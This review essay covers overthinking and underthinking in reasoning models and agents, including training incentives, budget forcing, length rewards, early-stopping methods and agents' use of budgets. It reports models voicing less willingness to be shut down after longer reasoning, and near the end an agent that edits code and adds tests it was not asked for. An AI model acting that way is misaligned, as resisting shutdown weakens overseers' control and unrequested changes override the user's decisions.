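Even stopping at the perfect point would improve accuracy in mathematics only slightly. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a stopping rule with access to the answer key would gain 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 problems. Guan and colleagues' figure for the 7B model on the same benchmark is similar, at 2.82. They report much larger losses in science and programming, which may be partly real and partly due to luck in choosing the best of many stopping points. Zhou and colleagues' rule would also save 39% of the tokens, so in mathematics overthinking mainly wastes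 tokens rather than reducing accuracy.

### Dropping a good idea too soon

Models can also think too little about a promising idea. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) called this underthinking. It found that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 often switched to a new approach, with words such as "alternatively", before following the current one far enough. The models switched more often in responses with wrong final answers.

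*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai et al., 2026) found the same association in newer models. Statements that abandon an approach were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. This doesn't prove that switching causes failure, since a model may switch because it is already stuck. Either way, a long trace may contain many short attempts and no thorough one, so it can be too long overall but too brief on the idea that would have worked.

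Underthinking can also mean giving up on a whole problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which models reasoned for longer as puzzles got harder, but past a certain difficulty reasoned less, even though they had tokens left. So models can reason too long about easy problems and too little about the hardest ones.

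For this reason, a low token count isn't a good target by itself. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests models on one set of questions where long reasoning is wasteful and another where it is needed, then combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, scored 95.3 on the first set and 9.8 on the second, for a combined score of 17.8.

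### How training could cause overthinking

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that software can check. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length. Like the goal of the broom that never stops filling its cauldron, this reward includes no penalty for effort. A habit of checking that corrects one answer in a thousand therefore raises the average reward, however many tokens it uses.

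The training algorithm may add to the problem. Lee and colleagues describe a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm gives attempt i a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If half the attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

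Suppose a model finds the right answer in 1,000 tokens and rechecks it for another 4,000. The training algorithm gives the rechecking the same credit as the reasoning that found the answer. If the rechecking instead leads the model to a wrong answer, the algorithm penalizes all the tokens equally, including the good reasoning at the start.

GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong attempt gets a penalty of 1/1,000 if the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, but only 1/10,000 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore favors longer attempts when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. This bias is a good explanation for long wrong traces, but it can't explain why a model would solve 2 + 3 thirteen times.

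Models may also overthink because of how the advantage is calculated. If a problem is so easy that every attempt is right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, not even that it could have stopped sooner. It may learn to check its work on hard problems, where checking sometimes helps, and keep checking on easy ones because training on them doesn't discourage it.

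Lee and colleagues tested DASH, a method that splits a reasoning trace wherever the model commits to an answer and rewards or penalizes each segment separately. They combined it with a version of GRPO that removes the length bias. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 56.95% with ordinary GRPO, 58.13% with the length bias removed, and 59.45% with DASH added. Models trained with DASH resolved contradictions in their reasoning more often, but their reasoning was no shorter. The experiment is therefore better evidence that credit assignment affects how well a model uses reflection than that it causes excess length.

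Training may also favor reflection for reasons unrelated to catching mistakes. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has. Yet models trained on examples with more reflection got more problems right at the first attempt, so developers could have good reason to keep such examples in the training data, even if the model later copies reflection it doesn't need.

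### A goal or a habit

Much overthinking continues even when it is clearly useless, which suggests that it is a habit. For example, converting 2 and 3 to Roman numerals can't make a model more certain of their sum. *APR* found almost as much redundancy in traces with right answers (39.8%) as in traces with wrong ones (42.5%). Hu and colleagues report that some models keep reasoning when told to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they have been given and start again.

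The wording of a question can also trigger long reasoning. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles, such as one that sets out the birthday paradox and then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the researchers added more irrelevant material, o3 did better, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

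Models may even have information that they fail to use. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether its current answer is right. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses this activity to predict how much more reasoning the model will do, though not how much it needs. The model itself may not be able to act on these signals, even though researchers can extract them.

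Other evidence better fits the idea that models are pursuing a goal. Models generally write more on harder problems, and the 1.5B model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment recovered from nearly all the false hints, so checking is sometimes useful. Plausibly, training rewarded checking because it helped on hard problems, and the model now checks in much the same way when checking can't help. This would be a learned habit with a useful origin, like the key-collecting agent's.

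Overthinking also differs from work expanding to fill the time available. When Zhou and colleagues raised one model's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of traces that reached the limit fell from 44% to 11%. These models used more tokens than they needed, but most traces ended on their own before the limit. Reasoning for longer also gained the models no further resources.

Gema and colleagues got a result closer to instrumental convergence when they asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that expressed willingness fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real, and the test recorded only what it said, not whether it would act to stay on.

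## Setting how long a model reasons

Developers and users can control when a model stops reasoning. Software can interrupt the model or make it continue, training can teach it to keep to a requested length, and a monitor can end the reasoning once the answer seems settled. Experiments with these controls show what models do when they are made to reason longer than they otherwise would.

### Budget forcing

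A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, then gives its answer. Budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*, uses this marker to control how long the model reasons. To cut the reasoning short, software inserts the marker after a set number of tokens, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To prolong it, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it went through the letters again and corrected the count to three.

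Muennighoff and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that had no special training in long reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace for each, and chose 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were right. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the model to learn how to reason rather than the answers.

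The trained model scored 50% without forcing and 57% with it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. The score leveled off after about six continuations, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Later work found less benefit. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added "Wait" up to twice to the responses of four other models on the same test:

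| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers that the second "Wait" left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 56% of the time. Answers that changed sometimes changed back. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model first chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after one "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after another. The s1 model's score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because its answers also changed and then changed back.

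Wu also questioned the curve that made budget forcing look promising, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length. Most of the rise occurs because a model makes more mistakes when its reasoning is cut short, so the curve doesn't show that a model would benefit from reasoning for longer than it normally does.

Changing the wording doesn't solve the problem. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) alternated "Wait" with phrases such as "But hold on" to prevent endless repetition. One version of a 7B model did better than two alternatives at two, four and six continuations, but its score dipped at eight. One of the alternatives got worse throughout.

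Loops also occur without forcing, and they can reinforce themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) followed two traces in which a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, repeated itself endlessly. As each loop went on, the model assigned a rising probability to its most likely next token. Long repetition can therefore look like persistence when the model is only continuing a pattern, as GPT-4o mini seemed to do when it kept adding to a quantity that was already too high.

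*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model failed to finish 96% of its attempts at GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Forcing it to answer at the limit raised accuracy by 56 percentage points, so it had often reasoned enough to answer well but was still going. On AIME problems, which need more work, the gain was only 9 points.

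They then took a version of the model that had learned to reason briefly and made it continue up to four times, which added about 2,600 tokens per question. Accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

Forcing a model to continue when it would have stopped creates spare time artificially. The text it then writes is evidence of how useful the extra time is, but not of whether the model would have filled that time by itself.

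### Asking for a length

Models without special training are poor at following instructions about how long to reason, although giving such instructions would be simpler. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on grade-school math problems, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length made the reasoning only 1.7 times as long, and accuracy stayed flat.

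Muennighoff and colleagues had similar trouble. When they put a token limit in the prompt, their model kept to it in only two of five test runs. They also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, each meant to be about 100 tokens long. When they lowered this limit, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total number of tokens hardly changed.

Commercial models usually have effort settings, such as low, medium and high, instead of an exact token count. A higher setting tends to make the model reason for longer but doesn't fix the length. Some developers also offer adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. Users then don't have to guess how many tokens a problem needs, but they have to rely on the model to stop at the right time.

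The nearest equivalent in the s1 experiments was a pair of general prompts, one asking for short thinking and one for long. The long prompt increased both the amount of reasoning and the score, but the best AIME score with this method was 37%, compared with 57% for budget forcing. These results come from two runs of one model that was not trained to follow effort levels, so they are weak evidence about models with that training.

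### Rewarding a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to follow requests for a given length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 3,000 tokens" to each problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = C − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − tokens used|

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant 0.0003 sets how much missing the target length matters compared with a wrong answer.

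Suppose the request is for 3,000 tokens and the model finds the right answer after 1,000. If it stops there, it misses the target by 2,000 tokens and gets a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it writes another 2,000 tokens and keeps the answer, it gets 1, whether or not the extra text contains useful reasoning. Even if the extra text had a 50% chance of spoiling the answer, the model would get 0.5 on average by continuing, still more than 0.4.

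Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that this reward encourages a model to match the length even when fewer tokens would do. They trained another version, L1-Max, that treats the requested length as a maximum:

reward = C × clip(α × (requested tokens − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here α is a positive constant, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. With α also set to 0.0003, the two rewards for a right answer compare as follows when the request is 3,000 tokens:

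| Tokens used | Reward with an exact target | Reward with a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With a maximum length, padding never raises the reward and usually lowers it, but this reward can make a model stop too soon. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens and a 100% chance after 3,000. Stopping early earns an average reward of 0.6 and continuing earns 0.5, so training would favor the less accurate choice. A smaller α would reduce this problem but weaken the incentive to save tokens.

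The experimental results fit these incentives. The exact-target model used about the same number of tokens on easy and hard problems. L1-Max varied its token use with difficulty and often did better with as few as half the tokens. When asked for 4,096 tokens instead of 512, the trained model used words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as often, relative to the length of the text. Some of that checking was probably useful, because accuracy also rose with length.

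On mathematics problems, the exact-target model's average reasoning length was within about 3% of the requested length. The typical error on a single problem was larger, about 18%, because overshoots and undershoots partly cancelled out in the average. On general-knowledge questions, the average error rose to about 41%, mostly at the larger budgets, where long reasoning had little use.

The Korean company Naver has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how it trained a model with both rewards, using five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Naver used the exact target for about 300 steps, to teach the model to follow the budget, and then the maximum for about 100, to shorten its reasoning where possible.

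### Training limits that become habits

A token limit can change how long a model reasons even if the reward has no term for length. Reinforcement learning usually cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens to reduce computing costs, and an attempt that hasn't reached an answer by then gets no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, then tested it on AIME problems with higher limits.

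The trained model scored 35 points higher than the base model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but 30 points lower with a limit of 64,000. At the higher limit, the base model used an average of 27,300 tokens, while the trained model used only 5,000. The trained model's reasoning barely lengthened when the limit rose sixteenfold, even though longer reasoning helped the base model on these problems. All 18 training runs, across three model families, showed the same reversal.

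The cause appears to be training on reasoning that the cap cut short. When Zavidnyi and colleagues had a model imitate artificially shortened traces, it lost the ability to benefit from a larger budget, which didn't happen with naturally short traces. Reinforcement learning did less damage on easier problems, where fewer attempts would reach the cap. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the loss at the largest allowance was 7 points after training on grade-school problems and 22 on harder ones.

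This is the reverse of Parkinson's law, and it supports the view that a model's reasoning length is largely a habit from training. A habit of short reasoning can be useful where longer reasoning adds little. On LiveCodeBench, a version trained with the 8,000-token cap averaged 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300 and scored only 1 point lower.

### Stopping when the answer settles

A fixed limit does not adjust to how the reasoning is going. Guan and colleagues found that the share of surplus reasoning differed by an average of 20 points between two attempts by the same model at the same question. A limit that suits one attempt may therefore be wrong for another.

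Before reasoning models existed, Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time (2016), in which a neural network learns how many internal steps to take on each input. The network produces a halting probability at every step and stops once these probabilities add up to nearly 1. Training penalizes extra steps, so the network learns to continue only when doing so reduces its errors enough to outweigh the penalty.

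*SanSi* (2026) describes a model with a similar mechanism. The model can pass a question through the same layers up to eight times, and it stops when its cumulative exit probability exceeds one half. It averaged 4.5 passes and answered 72.0% of questions correctly, the same percentage as when it made all eight passes.

Most early-exit methods for language models work from outside the network, looking for signs in the reasoning that more of it won't help. One approach, which did very badly in Min and colleagues' experiments, is to stop when several trial answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports similar losses for CertaIndex, a method of this kind. With its default settings, CertaIndex saved 77% to 90% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 56 to 70 points. Even the setting that waits longest before stopping lowered accuracy by about 32 points on the same development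 questions.

Another method, DEER, stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* found that DEER kept accuracy close to that of full reasoning while saving tokens. But trial answers use tokens too, so the method can use more than it saves if it checks too often and rarely stops. In Min and colleagues' tests, DEER made one 8B model use about four times as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond as it would have without the method.

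Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, uses a small model to check whether each reasoning step is similar in meaning to the one before. PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer only at these repetitive steps, and records the model's confidence in it. It stops the reasoning if confidence is above 98% and the answer is the same at the next repetitive step. Across five models, this saved 26% of tokens without reducing average accuracy.

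### Comparing the methods

In October 2026, Qian, Shi and colleagues, in *SOMA*, compared several stopping methods on 2,117 questions in mathematics and science. Their own method, SOMA, pauses the reasoning about every 256 tokens. A separate model then estimates the probability p that the reasoning has reached an answer and "keeps re-verifying it without naming any specific remaining concern". SOMA adds up this evidence in a running score S:

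S ← max(0, S + ln(p / (1 − p)))

An estimate above 50% raises the score, S, and one below 50% lowers it. When S first becomes positive, SOMA inserts a reminder that the recent checks may be adding nothing and resets S to zero. If S then reaches a set threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning. The threshold for Qwen3-8B was low enough that a single later estimate of 57% reached it. R1-Distill-Llama-8B needed one estimate of 82%, or several lower ones above 50%.

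| Method | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Tokens saved | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 91.0% | – | 84.4% | – |
| Budget forcing (to shorten) | 90.4% | 8% | 84.6% | 5% |
| DEER | 88.1% | 54% | 78.1% | 26% |
| Dynasor-CoT | 91.4% | 6% | 85.0% | 13% |
| SOMA | 91.3% | 36% | 84.8% | 16% |

Dynasor-CoT checks whether trial answers agree. It did not lower accuracy here, but it saved few tokens on Qwen3-8B. DEER saved the most tokens but lost the most accuracy. It did better elsewhere, which suggests that these methods are sensitive to the model and the questions.

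SOMA has the best balance in the table, but the token counts favor it because they leave out the separate model it has to call at every pause. The averages also depend heavily on easy questions, since 62% of the set is grade-school math. SOMA raised Qwen3-8B's score on 60 AIME problems from 66.7% to 73.3%, but this is a difference of four problems, and each model attempted each problem only once.

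In a smaller test, reminders alone shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 16% with no loss of accuracy. The model was still free to continue, so it could evidently stop some of its unnecessary checking when reminded. The reminders shortened R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning by only 3%.

Guan and colleagues estimated how much a perfect stopping method could save. They calculated the smallest budget that would match the accuracy of full reasoning, using their records of how accurate each model would have been at every stopping point.

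| What a perfect method may choose | Share of full-reasoning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| For each question, full reasoning or none | 71.4% |
| For each question, a token limit | 35.0% |
| For each attempt, when to stop | 14.2% |

The order was certain in advance because a method that can stop each attempt at any point can make any choice the others can. The size of the savings is less certain because lucky trial answers inflate it, as they also inflate the measures of overthinking. Guan and colleagues tested three published methods, one of each kind, and each fell short of the ideal for its kind.

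A wider audit in November 2026, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a similar result. It tested methods on five models and found none that was consistently best. DEER and PUMA were among those that better balanced accuracy and computation on several models, while more aggressive methods often lost much accuracy. In one comparison on mathematics and science questions, TERMINATOR scored 28.6%, compared with 74.9% for full reasoning.

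## Agents with a task and a large budget

A reasoning model that reasons for too long wastes tokens on one answer. An agent can also search the web, start experiments, edit files and launch other agents, so its budget may be set in tool calls, dollars or days, and its unnecessary work can leave changes the user has to deal with. Most experiments on agents raise or lower the budget and measure how much of it they use. There is less evidence on whether agents stop once they have done what the user asked, and much of it comes from the companies that make them.

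### A higher limit on searches

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-research agents two tools, one that ran a search and one that read a page, and limited the number of calls to each. An agent worked until it gave an answer or used up either allowance. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions whose answers are hard to find online, three limits gave these averages per question:

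| Limit on each tool | Searches | Pages read | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |

The agent searched much more with a limit of 30 than with a limit of 10, but the lower limit must have cut many runs short, so the increase isn't evidence that the agent fills spare time. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added about half a search, and the agent left 86% of the searches it was allowed unused.

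Liu and colleagues report that the agent stopped when it judged an answer good enough or when it was stuck, with plenty of room left in its context window. About seven of every eight answers were wrong, so it usually stopped without having succeeded.

The agent in these runs had no running count of the calls it had left, and an agent can't deliberately fill an allowance it isn't shown. Liu and colleagues therefore built a tracker that shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many remain after every tool result. With a limit of 100 calls, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, and two other models also improved. As the limit rose, the agent with the tracker kept improving after the agent without it had leveled off.

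Showing an agent its budget may therefore lead it to do more work, some of it useful. But the tracker also includes an instruction to make the best use of resources, and begins with advice on how to search at different budget levels. The gain could come from this encouragement as much as from the count.

Another test used a version of budget forcing for tool calls. Each time the agent proposed an answer, the software sent a message that it still had budget and should look at more sources. This improved the results for a while, then stopped helping. The test ended when the agent had declined five times in a row to use any tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents use whatever time they get.

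### A stated budget and a placebo

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to separate the effect of knowing the budget on an agent's spending from the effect of adding a sentence to its prompt. The agent received a short program with a bug and could submit up to ten corrected versions. After each attempt, it learned only how many hidden tests the program had passed. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

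The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and it covered everything the model read and wrote. The software enforced this limit in some conditions and, in the others, let the agent continue up to 40,000 tokens, a ceiling the prompt didn't mention. The placebo was a sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs, four on each of 136 tasks.

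| Condition | Added sentence | Limit enforced | Solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Information only | The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Silent limit | None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Placebo | A neutral remark | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Announced limit | The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

In the second row, the agents knew they had a budget of 1,532 tokens and used six times as much on average. They used 8% less than the baseline agents, but probably not because they were trying to use fewer tokens. The hidden ceiling ended 136 baseline runs and 121 of the runs with a stated budget. Those 15 fewer runs at the ceiling could account for a reduction of up to 600,000 tokens, which is more than the total reduction of about 440,000.

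The baseline agents seem to have spent most of their tokens on failed runs. They failed to solve the task in 144 runs and reached the ceiling in 136, so these were probably almost the same runs. At close to 40,000 tokens each, they would account for most of the 5.5 million tokens in that condition. The agents evidently finished quickly when they could fix the bug and kept trying when they couldn't.

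The high spending came from a loop that kept prompting the model for another attempt. This isn't over-verification, because the hidden tests determined when a program was correct and the model never had to judge whether it was finished.

Enforcing the limit cut the tokens used per solved program from 13,720 to 1,179, but it lowered the share of programs solved by 20 percentage points. Some of the runs it ended would have succeeded. On a smaller set of 18 programs, the agents solved 63.0% with a budget for one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. In a separate test, a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded in 11.1% of its runs when no limit was enforced and in none when one was.

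Telling agents about the limit didn't help. Their success rate was 2.8 points lower than that of agents shown an irrelevant sentence as a placebo, though the difference could be chance. A countdown after every attempt made no difference either. The placebo raised the success rate by 7.2 points over a limit with no message. If an irrelevant sentence can do that, we should be cautious about the gains from Liu and colleagues' tracker, which they compared with no message.

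Larger models may respond more to information about time in a prompt, as GPT-6 Astra did in the AgentTime tests. But those instructions specified how long the agent should work, whereas Nabi and colleagues' sentence only stated how much it could use. A model can follow an instruction to work for a set time without any skill at managing a budget.

### Training an agent to use its allowance

A stated budget may have little effect on a model if budgets never mattered in its training. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. They trained separate models for limits on steps, tokens and API calls (requests from the agent's code to the apps). The prompt included the total and remaining budget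 at every turn.

Lamb and colleagues rewarded the 9-billion-parameter model only for completing tasks and told it its budget throughout. Its spending changed with the difficulty of the task but stayed fairly even across stated budgets. This is the clearest evidence so far on whether a larger budget alone makes an agent spend more.

Models trained with penalties for overspending, by contrast, generally used more steps and tokens when they had a larger budget, most clearly on hard tasks. Part of this increase was necessary, because the smallest budgets were too small for the hardest tasks. API calls rose sharply with task difficulty but changed comparatively little when only the budget rose.

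The number of steps and the number of API calls may differ because an agent can make several calls in one step. Three of the trained models made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and about 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. They may therefore have used some of the extra steps for work they would otherwise have fit into fewer. An agent that spreads the same calls over more steps takes longer without doing more, like Parkinson's elderly lady with her postcard.

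Some of the rewards also give an agent a reason to spend more when its budget is larger. They charge for resources from the first action, and they measure the charge as a share of the budget:

share used = C / B

Here B is the agent's budget and C is how much of it the agent has used. One more step uses a tenth of a 10-step budget but only about a thirtieth of a 32-step budget. An agent that weighs this fraction against the step's likely benefit should take more steps on the same task when its budget is larger. In the shop, a third check of the sales table could be worthwhile with a 32-step budget but not with a 10-step one.

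Other rewards don't penalize the agent until it exceeds its limit, so extra activity within the limit doesn't lower its reward. The simplest gives full credit for success within the budget and none for success beyond it. It did almost as well as the best of the more complex rewards. A developer who used it could end up with an agent that respects every limit but has no incentive to finish below it.

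### Six days and $3,000

Longer projects give an agent more time to fill. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and further credit for graphics processors. Each had to answer the central question of an unpublished AI paper and write up the result for a leading conference, and that paper's original authors then graded the work. The agents' instructions encouraged them to use what remained of their budgets, but both left more than half of their token budgets unspent.

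One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It kept to a negative result for the rest of the project, although more than 100 hours remained. It then took its paper through ten rounds of automated review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". The human authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

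The researchers count the unspent money as a failure to manage resources, and say that a person in the same position might have worked on the paper until the deadline. But they also argue that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central faults. If they are right, stopping was sensible, because an agent that can't think of anything likely to change the verdict has little to gain from another day of revisions. The failure was in the research, and spending the rest of the money might only have added to its cost.

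A repeat of one project supports this reading. The researchers gave the project to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, with the same budgets. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and began to test a candidate solution at scale only when little was left. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses, including underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

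The setup could have produced most of the difference in spending between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol has a stronger tendency to keep working. The researchers had put Codex inside a second loop. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the software sent the review back and restarted the agent. Codex also ran in a mode that coordinates several agents at once, which uses tokens faster.

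### How well agents forecast their own costs

To decide whether to continue, an agent has to estimate how much more work the task needs and how likely it is to succeed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability in five models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant:

1. The agent attempts a task without a budget limit, while the researchers record what it spends at each turn.
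2. They show the same model the record up to a given turn.
3. The model gives a range for the budget it still needs, or declares the task impossible.
4. They compare the forecast with what happened, and repeat this for every turn except the last.

The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On the software repairs, the models' predicted ranges contained the true cost between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting.

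They were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly warned of failure in the last fifth.

These two errors can keep an agent working when it should stop. Suppose reconciling the sales table with a bank statement would be worth $10 to the shop's owner. The agent estimates that it has a 70% chance of succeeding if it spends another $2, so it expects a net gain of $5. If the real chance is 10% and the real cost is $4, continuing loses $3 on average. The agent would look unable to stop, even though it was applying the right rule to wrong estimates.

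Lin and colleagues tried ending each run when the model declared its task impossible. This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, because the models sometimes gave up on tasks they would have completed. If 40 of every 100 runs fail and every run uses the same number of tokens, the rule saves 11% to 26% of all tokens and loses about two to four successes. The rule is worth using for routine work, but not when each success is valuable.

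Training improved feasibility judgments more than cost estimates. Training a small Qwen model on examples of correct forecasts raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training by reinforcement learning, its cost ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. An agent may therefore learn to recognize an infeasible task well before it can tell a user what a feasible one will cost.

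### Checking instead of finishing

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives the most detailed account of an agent that checks too much. The company gave AI models 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project by themselves. The goal was 30 proteins that attach to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11.

Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, at different effort settings. In one, it gave up partway through on the requirement to ignore GDF-11 and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours.

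Anthropic attributes the failures to self-verification loops. Opus 5 also built elaborate systems for checking results in other biology tasks before it had any results. Several times it spent hours debugging such a system and ran out of time for the task itself. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 over-engineers code and gives too much weight to marginal changes that don't improve the code's overall quality.

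This only superficially resembles the broom that keeps adding water to a full cauldron, because the agent was checking its work before it had produced 30 designs. An agent that maximized its chance of success would produce all 30 first and then spend the remaining hours checking them, since checking earlier takes time from the missing designs and makes failure more likely. A habit of checking, applied at the wrong moment, is a better explanation than an attempt to make success certain. The eight silent hours are harder to interpret, since a silent agent may be checking, waiting for a program or stuck.

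The protein project also had only three runs, and two of them used a model version that Anthropic never released. Reports from people who tried Opus 5 before its release are broader but less precise. Users at Anthropic said it kept verifying answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings. Outside users noticed that it sometimes did worse at those settings.

Some of the excess comes from developers' instructions. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that Opus 5 checks its work without being asked, so telling it to add a final verification step, or to have another agent verify the result, makes it check too much. The guide advises removing these instructions, which it says saves tokens with no loss of quality. It gives the same advice about software that adds a separate verification stage.

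Many of these instructions presumably helped earlier models that checked too little, but such instructions can make newer models do unnecessary work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which explored more than its predecessors before starting work. Developers had written prompts such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" for models that used their tools too rarely, and the same prompts made newer models use them too often.

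### Work that nobody requested

Scope expansion means adding steps or deliverables the user did not ask for. Unlike over-verification, it changes the task. Checking the sales table a tenth time costs the owner a little money, while reorganizing the sales folder without being asked might break something.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 often did more than it was asked during training, particularly when writing code. It added fixes, tests and files, and it reorganized code. Anthropic used software to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes and had various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full. In every transcript they read in full, Opus 5 told the user what it had added, though sometimes only in part.

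In one episode, a user asked Opus 5 to explain a feature it had built. While preparing the explanation, it found a mistake in its code. It noted in its reasoning that the user had asked for an explanation, not changes, and it considered describing the fix and asking permission. It made the fix anyway, added six tests and edited two pieces of documentation. It told the user about all of this and offered to undo it.

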